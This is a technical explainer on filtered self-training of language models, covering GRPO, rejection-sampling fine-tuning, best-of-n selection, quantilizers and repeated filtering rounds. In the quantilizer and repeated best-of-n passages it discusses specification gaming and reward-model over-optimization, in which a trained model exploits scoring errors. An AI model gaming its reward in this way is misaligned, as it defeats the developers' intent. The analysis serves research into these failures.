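In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a model only on its correct outputs, raising their probability, and another only on its incorrect outputs, lowering theirs. Each copy generated its own outputs throughout training, eight per prompt, on the 7,500 problems of the MATH training set.

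Penalizing a failed output raises the logits of the other outputs, whereas discarding it leaves the model unchanged. In the previous section's example, the model samples A, B and C, which pass, with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, and D, which fails, with probability 0.4. Penalizing a sample of D changes the logits of A, B, C and D in the proportions +0.1, +0.3, +0.2 and −0.6, so the logits of all three passing outputs rise. Reinforcing a sample of A lowers the logits of B and C, even though they also pass.

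Because the penalty falls on D only 40% of the time, it has the same average effect as training on the survivors alone. Differences between the trained models therefore come from small batches, repeated steps and step size. Chance in a small batch matters more when training on successes, because the passing outputs that happen to be sampled become more likely at the expense of the others, and are then more likely to be sampled again. Once every output to a prompt passes, a model that learns only from failures stops changing on that prompt, while a model that learns only from successes keeps narrowing its range of outputs.

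To see whether the narrowing was real, Zhu and colleagues measured the share of MATH test problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves at least once in a given number of attempts.

| Training | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 83.7 | 91.6 | 96.9 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 81.6 | 86.2 | 91.2 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 86.9 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
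| GRPO | 76.3 | 85.6 | 90.6 | 95.5 |

Training only on successes raised single-attempt accuracy by almost 11 points. But with four or more attempts per problem, that model did worse than the base model, and at 256 attempts it was 5.7 points behind because it had lost problems that the base model could solve occasionally. The model trained only on failures had no such loss. When Zhu and colleagues combined the two signals and gave successes a tenth of the weight of failures, the model solved 76.6% of problems on one attempt and 96.7% within 256.

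In another test they used Qwen3-4B, which can reason at length before it answers, with that mode switched off. Training on failures alone raised its single-attempt accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it reaches with the mode on, while training on successes alone did not improve it. Their explanation is that reinforcing successes strengthens whatever the model already does most, even when it is capable of a better approach.

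Penalties also have a serious weakness, because they don't show the model what to do instead. Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline noticeably when they trained on failures alone for hundreds of steps. Separately, *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that training on successes alone and training on failures alone worked about equally well where the model was already suited to the task. On logic puzzles, where the model was not already suited to the task, successes alone were consistently better.

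### GRPO as filtered training with the failures left in

In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues argue that GRPO, as applied to language models, is hardly reinforcement learning. The verifier rewards only the finished output, and GRPO gives every token in that output the same weight, so writing an answer amounts to a single choice among all possible answers. With pass/fail scores, passing outputs in a group share one positive weight and failing outputs share one negative weight. GRPO's update is then fine-tuning on the passes and doing the reverse on the failures.

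The name "filtered iterative" supervised fine-tuning can mislead, because in the version that matches GRPO, the filter only sorts outputs into successes and failures, and the model trains on both. That version weights successes and failures equally, whereas GRPO weights each success more heavily when fewer than half the group passes and each failure more heavily when more than half does. The exact weights seem to matter little. On GSM8K, the equal-weight version scored 55.7% against GRPO's 55.9% with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and 76.4% against 78.2% with the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

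Samineni and colleagues also ran a version that discards failures, like the filter described in earlier sections. On GSM8K it trailed GRPO by 2.6 to 4.7 points across the four models they tested. On Countdown, a puzzle that asks for a target number from a few given ones, training on successes alone beat GRPO by 6.3 points on the 0.5-billion-parameter model but trailed it by 17.9 on the 1.5-billion-parameter one. Training on failures alone scored zero on Countdown with both models. This could be because a penalty helps only when the model's other answers include good ones, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller model also started below 1% on GSM8K, and training on failures alone raised it to 55.3% there.

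Penalizing failures can also make wrong answers longer. GRPO spreads an output's weight over its tokens, so a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one. On Countdown, the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote much longer wrong answers when it trained on failures, while training on successes alone left the length roughly constant.

### Few problems and old samples

The largest consistent gap comes from *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026), which tested the filter under much harder conditions. It trained Qwen3-4B-Base on synthetic counting problems, in which the model starts from a range of integers, applies some filters and transformations, and reports one number, such as a median. Each method trained on the same small sets of problems. One set had 100 easy problems, another had 100 of mixed difficulty, and a third, curated set kept the 73 mixed problems that the base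 model solved between one and seven times in eight attempts.

For rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), Chaudhry sampled 192 outputs per problem from the base model, once, and trained on all the distinct correct ones. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of settings for RFT on each problem set, 27 runs in all, and did no such search for GRPO, so that poor tuning of RFT could not explain a win for GRPO. Each figure below is the average of three training runs.

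| Training problems | RFT | GRPO | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 |
| Mixed | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 |
| Curated | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 |

The base model scored 67.3%, so a single round of RFT barely moved it. Before training, Chaudhry predicted that the curated problems would give RFT most of GRPO's advantage, reasoning that GRPO wins by ignoring problems that are too easy or too hard. Instead, RFT did 2.7 points worse on the curated set than on the mixed one. Scores moved about as much, 2.3 points, when the same model ran on a different machine, so the result shows only that curation did not help.

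Resampling helped somewhat. RFT reached 70.1% after three rounds on the curated problems, with each round sampling from the model that the previous round produced. That recovers 3.2 of the 10.9 points, but the gain is again close to the variation between machines, and the three-round version also took more training steps.

One of Chaudhry's reasons for caution is that models trained with GRPO wrote longer answers, more of which hit the length limit and counted as wrong. This cannot explain GRPO's lead on the main test, since GRPO still led by at least 6.0 points when every cut-off RFT answer counted as right and every cut-off GRPO answer as wrong. On a set of harder problems, GRPO hit the limit on 20% to 55% of its answers, and Chaudhry draws no conclusion there.

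The RFT version also had no cap on survivors per problem. In the mixed set, 34 of the 100 problems were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 survivors. GRPO also gained most on hard problems. On the 100 hardest test problems it scored 41% to 58%, compared with 29% for the base model and 23% to 30% for RFT. A cap might have narrowed the gap between RFT and GRPO, but nobody has tested that here. The gap also doesn't isolate the effect of learning from failures, because GRPO refreshed its samples 300 times, compared outputs within a group and, on the curated set, used a higher learning rate and drew more samples.

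### Why the gaps differ

The studies show a possible pattern when ordered by number of training problems. The last column gives GRPO's lead, in points, over the survivors-only method.

| Study | Model | Training problems | New samples | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, RAFT++ | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | about 860,000 | every iteration | 0.2 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 7,500 | every iteration | 2.2 |
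| Samineni and colleagues, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7,500 | every iteration | 3.3 |
| Carrino and colleagues, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 1,800 | every batch | 4.0 |
| Chaudhry, three rounds | Qwen3-4B-Base | 73 | three times | 7.7 |
| Chaudhry, one round | Qwen3-4B-Base | 73 | once | 10.9 |

The models, tests and filters all change from row to row, and the Countdown results would break the pattern, so the order is weak evidence. But repetition could plausibly explain it. At 1,024 prompts per iteration, 860,000 problems last about 840 iterations before any repeats, and 7,500 last about seven. Chaudhry's one-round model made four passes over an average of 91 survivors for each of 73 problems, so it trained on each problem about 365 times. The more often a model trains on the same problem, the more it learns particular answers and the less it gains from seeing them again. Reusing old samples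 adds to this, because they come from the base model and don't reflect what the model has since learned to do.

Chaudhry therefore sees no contradiction with the smaller gaps. The results show that survivors sampled once from the base model were not enough on this task, but leave open what filtering would achieve with fresh samples at every step.

Model size may matter as well. When Carrino and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with RAFT, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 41.5% to 14.1%, while GRPO raised it to 50.9%. Within 20 steps, the RAFT model's outputs had shrunk to almost nothing. Carrino and colleagues attribute this to the absence of negative feedback, but their reward may have contributed. It gave 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format, and RAFT keeps the highest-scoring output for each prompt even if all of them are wrong. RAFT could therefore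 train the model on very short wrong answers in the right format. GRPO used the same reward without collapsing, so its penalty on below-average outputs probably protected the model.

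## Best-of-n: a pass mark set by the competing samples

Under best-of-n, the rule used in RAFT and *Llama 2*, an output has to beat the best of the other n − 1 samples, so the pass mark changes every time the developer samples. The mark rises with n on average. With n = 4, the best of the three competitors sits on average at the 75th percentile of the policy's own scores, and with n = 16, the best of the fifteen sits at about the 94th.

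### Which outputs win

Assume no two outputs have the same score. Let F be the cumulative distribution of the policy's scores, so that F(y) is the share of its outputs that score no higher than y. A sample y wins if all n − 1 others score lower, which happens with probability F(y)^(n−1). Any of the n samples could be y, so the winner's density is n·F(y)^(n−1) times the original density. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) gives the density in this form. In best-of-4, an output at the top becomes four times as probable, one at the 63rd percentile keeps its old probability, and the median output becomes half as probable.

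When single outputs have a sizeable probability, repeats and ties matter, and Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) give the exact formula in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. The winner scores no higher than y only if all n samples score no higher than y, which has probability F(y)^n. Subtracting the probability that the winner scores strictly lower than y gives the probability that y wins.

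In the earlier four-output example, output C scores 6. Two samples both score 6 or less with probability 0.6² = 0.36, and both score less than 6 with probability 0.4² = 0.16, so best-of-2 selects C with probability 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20.

| Output | Score | Old probability | F | Best-of-2 | Best-of-4 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| B | 7 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
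| C | 6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| D | 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

Under the fixed pass mark of 6, C's probability grew by a factor of 1.67. Under best-of-2 it doesn't change, and under best-of-8 it falls almost to zero, although C's score is still 6. B's probability rises until n = 4 and then falls, because a larger group is more likely to contain A.

Only the order of the scores matters in best-of-n. Lowering C's score from 6 to 5.9 would have removed C under the fixed mark, but it changes nothing here because C still ranks above D. Each prompt also contributes exactly one surviving sample, so easy prompts can't crowd out hard ones as they do under an uncapped fixed mark.

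Best-of-n maximizes a transformed version of the score rather than the score itself. Developers often use reinforcement learning to maximize a policy's average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the original policy. The optimal policy multiplies each output's original probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. If the reward is log F and β is 1/(n − 1), the multiplier is F^(n−1), exactly the best-of-n weighting. Gui and colleagues describe this equivalence as reinforcement learning on a transformed reward that preserves the order of the scores. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) also compares the two distributions by their density ratios.

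The transformed reward flattens near the top. Moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile adds 0.18 to log F, while moving from the 99th to the 99.9th adds only 0.009, so a policy that already beats nearly all its competitors gains little from a higher score. But a mediocre sample seldom wins, so with enough competitors, a method that alternates between excellent and useless answers can produce more winners than a consistent one with a better average rank.

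### Win rate and distance from the original policy

Researchers usually judge best-of-n by its win rate, which is how often the selected output beats one fresh sample from the original policy, counting a tie as half a win. Without ties, each of the n + 1 samples is equally likely to be the best, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1). This is 67% for n = 2, 80% for n = 4 and 89% for n = 8. Ties lower the win rate, so n/(n + 1) is an upper limit.

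The KL divergence from the original policy is the average, over winners, of the log of the growth factor, which is log n + (n − 1)·log F. A winner's F is the largest of n numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the log of that maximum averages −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

Several earlier papers had used this formula as an equality. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound, because the derivation assumes that samples never repeat. In the four-output example, samples repeat often.

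| n | Win rate, ceiling | Win rate, four outputs | KL, upper bound | KL, four outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 65.0% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 77.9% | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 88.9% | 86.0% | 1.20 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 95.0% | 3.62 | 2.30 |

Once A is among the samples, drawing more can't improve the result. The selected distribution approaches "always A", whose divergence from the original is log(1/0.1), or 2.30, while the formula keeps growing with n. The win rate can't exceed 95% because a fresh sample is also A one time in ten, and a draw counts as half a win. Beirami and colleagues use a simpler case, a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Its divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, nor its win rate 75%.

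For a language model, the size of the error depends on the prompt. When the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model answered a question with few likely answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula's estimate was already well above the true divergence at n of about 20. The formula is nearly exact for long, open-ended answers, because they almost never repeat. Studies that relied on it therefore overstated how far best-of-n moves a model, and the method's real trade-off between win rate and divergence is at least as good as they reported.

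### Comparison with the best possible rule and with a fixed mark

Gui and colleagues found that the policy with the highest win rate for a given KL divergence multiplies each output's probability by e^(cF), where the constant c sets how far the policy may move. Best-of-n multiplies it by F^(n−1) instead, and they found that its win rate is always less than one percentage point below the optimum. The table uses their formulas and, for a fixed mark, those of Beirami and colleagues, assuming that no outputs repeat.

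| n | KL of best-of-n | Highest possible win rate at that KL | Best-of-n | Fixed mark at that KL | Fixed mark using n samples on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 67.6% | 66.7% | 58.8% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.4% | 80.0% | 73.5% | 87.5% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 89.0% | 88.9% | 85.0% | 93.8% |

At equal divergence, a fixed mark does worse than best-of-n because it raises the probability of every passing output by the same factor, however high the output scores. But it does better for the same amount of computation. If a developer resamples until an output passes, a mark that half the outputs meet takes two samples on average, and the result beats an unfiltered output 75% of the time, compared with 67% for best-of-2. Its divergence is also higher, at 0.69 against 0.19. Beirami and colleagues leave open how best to balance computation, score and divergence, and suggest combining the two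 rules.

A policy can have a near-optimal win rate without a near-optimal average score, because win rate counts a narrow win and a huge one equally. Gui and colleagues note that this makes win rate the wrong goal when scores have a meaningful scale. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) compares average scores instead. It proves that if n is e raised to a given KL divergence, best-of-n approaches the optimal policy for that divergence as outputs get longer. The proof assumes that the model picks each token independently of the ones before it and that an output's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. Neither assumption holds for real language models, so the result may explain why best-of-n does well in practice, but it can't guarantee it. All of these comparisons also assume that the score is accurate. When it isn't, a policy with a high win rate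 can produce poor outputs, as *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) points out.

### When the score is only right or wrong

A 0/1 score only separates correct samples from incorrect ones, so best-of-n often has to break ties. Suppose the policy solves a prompt 20% of the time. Best-of-4 selects a correct output with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. In the other 41% of cases, all four samples score zero and best-of-4 keeps one of them by tie-break. A model that imitated the selected outputs perfectly would solve the prompt 59% of the time, while one that imitated only correct outputs would always solve it.

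Developers can add a second rule that drops the prompt whenever the winning sample is wrong. The surviving samples then have the same distribution as under a plain pass/fail filter. This rule makes the most difference on hard prompts.

| Pass rate | Best-of-4 winner is correct | Growth of a correct output, every winner kept | Growth of a correct output, wrong winners dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 3.9 | 100 |
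| 20% | 59% | 3.0 | 5 |
| 50% | 94% | 1.9 | 2 |
| 90% | 99.99% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Without the second rule, a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time contributes wrong answers to the training data 96% of the time. Partial credit doesn't fix this if the model can earn it without solving anything, as with the 0.1 points that Carrino and colleagues gave for correct formatting.

### Distilling best-of-n into a model

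A developer can also use best-of-n without training, by sampling n answers to each user's question and showing only the winner. This takes n times the compute of a single answer. Distilling best-of-n means training the model so that one sample from it follows the winner's distribution. RAFT and the *Llama 2* method do this by fine-tuning on the winners, which would reproduce the best-of-n distribution exactly with unlimited data.

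Gui and colleagues found that, with realistic amounts of data, fine-tuning on the winners barely improved on the original model. This method discards the other n − 1 samples, so they also trained on pairs of the best and worst samples for each prompt. On average, the log-probability gap between the two is larger in the true best-of-n distribution than in the original model by a fixed amount, (n − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)), which is 1 for n = 2 and about 18 for n = 8. Training towards this number spares the developer from guessing how strongly to optimize.

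The loss on pairs constrains only the gap between the two answers, so the model can reduce the loss by making both answers less likely, as long as the worse one's probability falls further. In practice, the lost probability tended to go to very long answers. Gui and colleagues fixed this by adding the fine-tuning loss on the winners with a weight of 0.005, which made the two losses contribute about equally. They call the combination BoNBoN.

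The BoNBoN experiments used Pythia-2.8b, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, on dialogue and summarization. BoNBoN came closer to the behaviour of true best-of-n than training on winners or on pairs alone. It also had a better balance between win rate and side effects than DPO and the related method IPO. When those two matched its win rate, they changed the model much more, in some cases nearly doubling the average length of its answers. The estimated KL divergence did not reflect this change in length, which makes it a poor measure of whether the model is otherwise unchanged. The same reward model ranked the training samples and judged the results, so the experiments measure how well the model learned that ranking, not whether people would prefer the answers.

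BoNBoN's gain from using the worst samples fits the comparisons in the previous section, although the worst of eight samples may still be a good answer.

### No output becomes more than n times as probable

An output can win only if the policy samples it. If its probability is p, it appears at least once among n samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is at most n·p. So best-of-n can make an output at most n times as probable as it was under the original policy. The same holds for any group of outputs, such as all the answers that contain working instructions for a weapon. If the original policy produces such an answer once in a million samples, best-of-16 selects one in at most 16 of every million runs.

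This limit doesn't depend on the score, so it would hold even if the reward model ranked the dangerous answers first every time. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has no such limit, because its multiplier e^(reward/β) grows with the reward. If an output starts with a probability of one in a million and has a reward 20β above that of every other output, the ideal solution gives it a probability of 99.8%.

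The bound holds only if every prompt's winner enters the training data, in which case the developer knows the limit before sampling anything. If the developer drops wrong winners, the limit becomes 1/P, as under a fixed pass mark, so it is loosest on prompts the model rarely solves. The probability of an output that wrongly passes the verifier grows just as much as that of a correct one.

The bound applies to only a single selection. If a developer runs best-of-4 separately on each step of a ten-step task, a particular ten-step sequence can become up to 4¹⁰ (about a million) times as probable. Selecting among four complete runs keeps the limit at 4. The increases also compound over several rounds of training, because each round samples from the policy that the previous round produced.

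Distillation weakens the guarantee further. The bound applies to the distribution of winners, which a model fine-tuned on a finite set of them only approximates. Because the same weights produce every output, fine-tuning can make even an output that never won more probable.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule with the same kind of limit before language models made best-of-n common. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her proposal, which she wrote for a 2016 workshop. She considered an agent whose goal leaves out something the operators care about, such as one that only has to win money on the stock market. A maximizer takes the most profitable action, even if it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that the operators trust, such as the actions a human would be likely to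 take, and picks at random from the top fraction q, ranked by expected utility.

A q-quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as probable as it is in the trusted distribution. Taylor used this to limit harm. If no action has negative harm, a 0.1-quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times that of sampling directly from the trusted distribution, however harmful particular actions are. If one human action in 100,000 would cause a crash, at most one in 10,000 of the quantilizer's actions would, even if the crash were very profitable.

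In the four-output example, a 0.5-quantilizer takes the top half of the probability, which is all of A and B and half of C, and doubles it. The result is 0.2 for A, 0.6 for B, 0.2 for C and nothing for D, with an average score of 7.4. Best-of-2 can also at most double an output's probability, but its average is only 6.7 because it nearly doubles only the outputs close to the top and still returns D 16% of the time. This agrees with Taylor's result that quantilizers are optimal among rules with the same limit on cost. The fixed pass mark of 6 is also a quantilizer, with q equal to its pass probability of 0.6, but the mark determines q, whereas a quantilizer normally has q set in advance.

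Filtering is one way to quantilize. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) ranked human demonstrations of three games by a flawed score and trained a network to imitate only the top fraction q. In one game, Hopper, a simulated robot has to travel forward without falling, but the score measured how far it leaned forward. The agent that maximized this score leaned until it fell over. In all three games, the quantilizers did better on the true objective than the maximizers. They clearly beat imitation of all the demonstrations only in Hopper, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games.

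Carey also explains that Taylor's guarantee assumes the demonstrations do reasonably well, on average, on whatever the score leaves out, and that the part left out has a limited upside. Suppose the score ignores the values of two rare actions, plus one million and minus one million, and each action makes up 0.1% of the demonstrations. These values cancel out on average in the demonstrations. But a 0.1-quantilizer that excludes the good action and keeps the bad one takes the bad one 1% of the time, for an expected loss of 10,000. Carey shows that if the part left out can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

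A quantilizer's safety depends mostly on the trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, and raises the question of where a trustworthy heap would come from. In filtered self-training, the heap is the model's own output. If a model gives harmful answers 10% of the time and the score favours them, best-of-8 can raise that rate to 57%. MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

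The limit applies equally to good outputs. A brilliant proof that the model writes once in 10,000 attempts can appear at most four times in 10,000 among the winners of best-of-4. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites Taylor's idea among methods that make agents optimize less strongly, but does not expect it to be a cost-effective safety measure, because it would restrict all of an agent's planning and execution. Developers who want large gains have to raise n or run more rounds, which loosens the bound.

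## What repeated rounds of filtering converge to

Whether extra rounds keep changing a policy depends on the filter. To isolate the filter's effect, we assume for now that each new policy produces every output exactly as often as it occurred among the previous policy's survivors. Restarting from the original weights then gives the same policy as continuing from the latest ones.

### A fixed filter finishes in one round

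In the four-output example, one round with a pass mark of 6 removes D and leaves the relative odds of A, B and C unchanged. In the next round every output passes, so the survivors have the same proportions as the policy's outputs, and training on them changes nothing. After a hundred rounds B would still be three times as common as A, although A scores 10 and B scores 7.

The same holds for any filter that either always passes or always rejects a given output. After one round, the policy reaches its limit, which is the original distribution conditioned on passing. Outputs that pass keep the relative probabilities they had under the original policy.

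Those odds stay fixed only on average, because random sampling shifts them each round and the shifts accumulate. If a policy starts evenly split between two equally reliable methods and trains on eight survivors each round, the probability that two answers use different methods falls by an eighth per round on average, from 50% to about 15% after nine rounds. Larger samples slow this decline.

### When passing depends on chance

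Some outputs pass on one attempt and fail on another. A software test may give inconsistent results, or an agent may depend on a web server that is sometimes down. Imitating the survivors can't remove such failures, because nothing in the output distinguishes a lucky run from an unlucky one. (A slip such as 340 + 64 is different. It is part of the text, so perfect imitation removes it.)

If a strategy has share p of the policy's outputs and passes the filter with probability q, its share of the survivors is proportional to p·q. Each further round multiplies this by q again, so after t rounds the share is proportional to p·q^t.

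Suppose one strategy makes up 50% of the outputs and passes the filter 95% of the time, while another makes up 1% and always passes. The remaining 49% always fail, so they disappear after one round. The reliable strategy overtakes the common one when 0.5 × 0.95^t falls below 0.01, which happens at round 77. If the common strategy passes only half the time, this happens at round 6.

| Rounds | Reliable strategy's share, rival passes 95% | Reliable strategy's share, rival passes 50% |
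|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2.1% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 39% |
| 6 | 2.6% | 56% |
| 20 | 5.3% | over 99.9% |
| 77 | 51% | nearly 100% |
| 166 | 99% | nearly 100% |

The number of rounds a more reliable option needs to catch up with a more common one is the log of the starting ratio between their shares, divided by the log of the ratio between their pass probabilities. With Russo's pair of options, which succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and start out equally common, the better one needs 230 rounds to reach a 99% share. Published runs usually last three to five rounds, so large differences in reliability show up in their results but small ones barely do.

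A strategy's score affects selection only through its chance of passing the filter. Suppose the pass mark is 6 and an agent starts by choosing equally often between two strategies. One depends on a server that responds 90% of the time, and scores 10 when the server responds and 3 when it doesn't. The other always scores 6. The risky strategy averages 9.3 but passes only 90% of the time, while the steady one always passes. After 21 rounds, the agent uses the steady strategy 90% of the time. Its pass probability has risen from 95% to 99%, but its average score has fallen from 7.65 to 6.3.

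### Repeated best-of-n keeps going

Under best-of-n, the score needed to pass rises as the policy improves, so a second round raises scores further. If F is again the cumulative distribution of the original policy's scores, the winners' scores have the distribution F^n. If each new policy reproduces the winners exactly, a second round gives F^(n²), and t rounds match a single round of best-of-n^t from the original policy. For example, three rounds of best-of-4 equal one round of best-of-64.

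| Output | Score | Original | Fixed mark of 6, any number of rounds | Best-of-4, one round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.999 |
| B | 7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.001 |
| C | 6 | 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.10 | 0.0003 | about 0 |
| D | 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.03 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Average score | | 5.5 | 7.17 | 7.8 | 9.4 | 10.0 |

Repeated filtering stops changing the distribution of outputs only when all remaining outputs tie for the top score. A right-or-wrong verifier gives every correct output the same score, so filtering never changes the odds among correct answers. If a developer keeps the best of four samples in each round, even when that sample is wrong, the solve rate on a prompt that the model initially solves 1% of the time rises to 3.9%, 15%, 47% and 92% over four rounds.

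*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, turned this equivalence into a training method. The method distils best-of-n with a small n, such as 2, from an "anchor" copy of the model, then replaces the anchor with the newly trained model and repeats. *Faster WIND* (2024) describes a version in which the anchor is a moving average of the trained model, so the rounds blend together. A small n needs fewer samples: three rounds of best-of-4 take 12 per prompt, while best-of-64 takes 64. It is also less sensitive to errors in estimating how an output ranks, because a large n raises the estimate to a high power, which amplifies its errors.

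Repeated filtering still has the main danger of a large n. Sessa and colleagues note that too large an n eventually over-optimizes the reward model, meaning that the trained model exploits the reward model's mistakes. Ten rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to best-of-1,048,576. If the reward model ranks an output first and the original model writes it once in a million attempts, the output would appear 65% of the time after ten rounds, compared with at most four times in a million after one. With finite data, the output has to be sampled before filtering can select it. A developer who samples four answers to each of 10,000 prompts has about a 4% chance of seeing such an output in the first round.

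A developer can avoid this compounding by continuing to use best-of-n when the model answers users. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes training the model to supply good candidates for a fixed n. The model learns to mix its best responses with more varied ones, and the share of varied responses rises with n. Distilling the winner round after round reduces variety, because the trained model has to produce the best answer in a single attempt.

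### Filtering as expectation-maximization

The rule that multiplies each share by its chance of success is older than language models, and it also describes a population whose types reproduce at different rates. In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1997) analysed a version that Hinton had proposed in 1989 and connected it with expectation-maximization (EM), a statistical method for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. The "EM" in ReST-EM refers to this method.

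In expectation-maximization on a filter, the observed fact is that an output passed, and the hidden variable is which output it was. The expectation step computes the probability of each output given that it passed, p(y)·r(y)/P, which is the distribution of the survivors. The maximization step is fine-tuning, which fits a new policy to that distribution.

EM comes with a guarantee that needs no perfect imitation. Let p′ be the new policy, and P′ its pass probability:

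1. P′ is the sum of p′(y)·r(y) over all outputs.
2. Dividing by P shows that P′/P is at least the average of p′(y)/p(y) over the old policy's survivors.
3. The log of an average is never smaller than the average of the logs, so log P′ − log P is at least the average gain in log-probability on the survivors.

That average gain is the amount by which fine-tuning lowered the loss, so if the loss falls by 0.26, log P rises by at least 0.26. In the four-output example, a half-trained model with probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2 has lowered its loss by 0.26. Its pass probability has risen from 0.6 to 0.8, which raises log P by 0.29. The argument still holds when developers take many steps on one set of survivors, even though those steps no longer follow the policy gradient. Dayan and Hinton likewise found conditions under which the average return must rise even when the parameters change by a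 large amount.

The guarantee assumes unlimited survivors. With a finite set, a model can lower its loss by memorizing the samples, and its pass probability may then fall. When the developer pools survivors from many prompts, the guarantee covers only the average pass probability, so the pass probability on a particular prompt can still fall.

Peters and Schaal (2007) used a generalization of Dayan and Hinton's framework to turn learning from immediate rewards into reward-weighted regression, the score-weighted update described earlier. They applied it to robots in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-Weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* links the gain from a round to the variance in expected reward across the actions the policy takes. For a single choice, the gain equals that variance divided by the average reward. In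 the four-output example this is 5.25/5.5, or 0.95, which accounts for the rise from 5.5 to 6.45 under score weighting. Once all remaining actions have the same expected reward, the variance is zero and the policy stops changing.

The paper proves that the procedure converges to an optimal policy if the policy can represent any distribution. It also corrects a claim by Peters and Schaal that certain increasing transformations of the reward leave the best policy unchanged. These transformations can change the best policy, so the proof allows only linear ones.

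A pass mark is also a nonlinear transformation, since it turns every score into 0 or 1. Repeated filtering therefore maximizes the average transformed score, which is the pass rate, and in the example of the agent and the server this favours the steady strategy. Weighting by the raw score would instead multiply the odds of choosing the risky strategy by 9.3/6 in each round, and after five rounds the agent would choose it 90% of the time.

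### Imitating steps instead of whole answers

A real model can't exactly reproduce the answers that survive filtering, and this can help it. *RL-STaR* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) analyses STaR under the assumption that a model learns individual reasoning steps, each depending only on the one before. For example, 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 becomes 3 + 3 + 4, then 6 + 4, then 10. After each round, the model matches how often each step appears in the surviving answers, but it can't memorize which steps occurred together.

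In their smallest example, each problem takes two steps, and each step has one right and one wrong result. Two errors cancel out and give the right final answer, so the filter keeps some flawed reasoning. Suppose each step starts with a 60% chance of being right.

| Round | Chance that a step is right | Chance of a correct answer | Survivors with two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% | 31% |
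| 2 | 69% | 57% | 16% |
| 3 | 84% | 72% | 4% |
| 4 | 96% | 93% | 0.2% |

Correct steps occur together more often than errors do, so they are more common in the outputs that pass the filter than in the policy's outputs overall. Training on the outputs that pass makes correct steps more likely, and each round squares their odds.

If the second step can also depend on the original question, the model can memorize which pairs of errors cancel. It then imitates whole answers perfectly and behaves like the fixed filter above. After one round, every answer is correct and the training data stops changing, so 31% of the answers permanently contain two errors. Chang and colleagues argue that real models roughly satisfy the step-by-step assumption because they rely mostly on recent text, though a language model can read everything it has written.

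For longer problems, they measure each step by a number δ, which is 0 if the model guesses at random and 1 if it is always right. Suppose a step has M possible results. Let a be the product of the δ values of all the other steps, and b the product over all steps. In each round, the gap between the step's δ and 1 shrinks to (1 − a)/(1 + (M − 1)·b) of its size. This has three consequences:

- If the model beats random guessing at every step, every step improves in every round, and the policy converges to perfect reasoning.
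- If it guesses at exactly one step, the first round improves only that step. From then on, all steps improve.
- If it guesses at two or more steps, a and b are zero for every step, and nothing ever improves.

Filtering fails when two steps are guessed because getting one of them right doesn't make the final answer more likely to be right. Every way of taking that step has the same probability of passing, so the filter can't favour the correct one.

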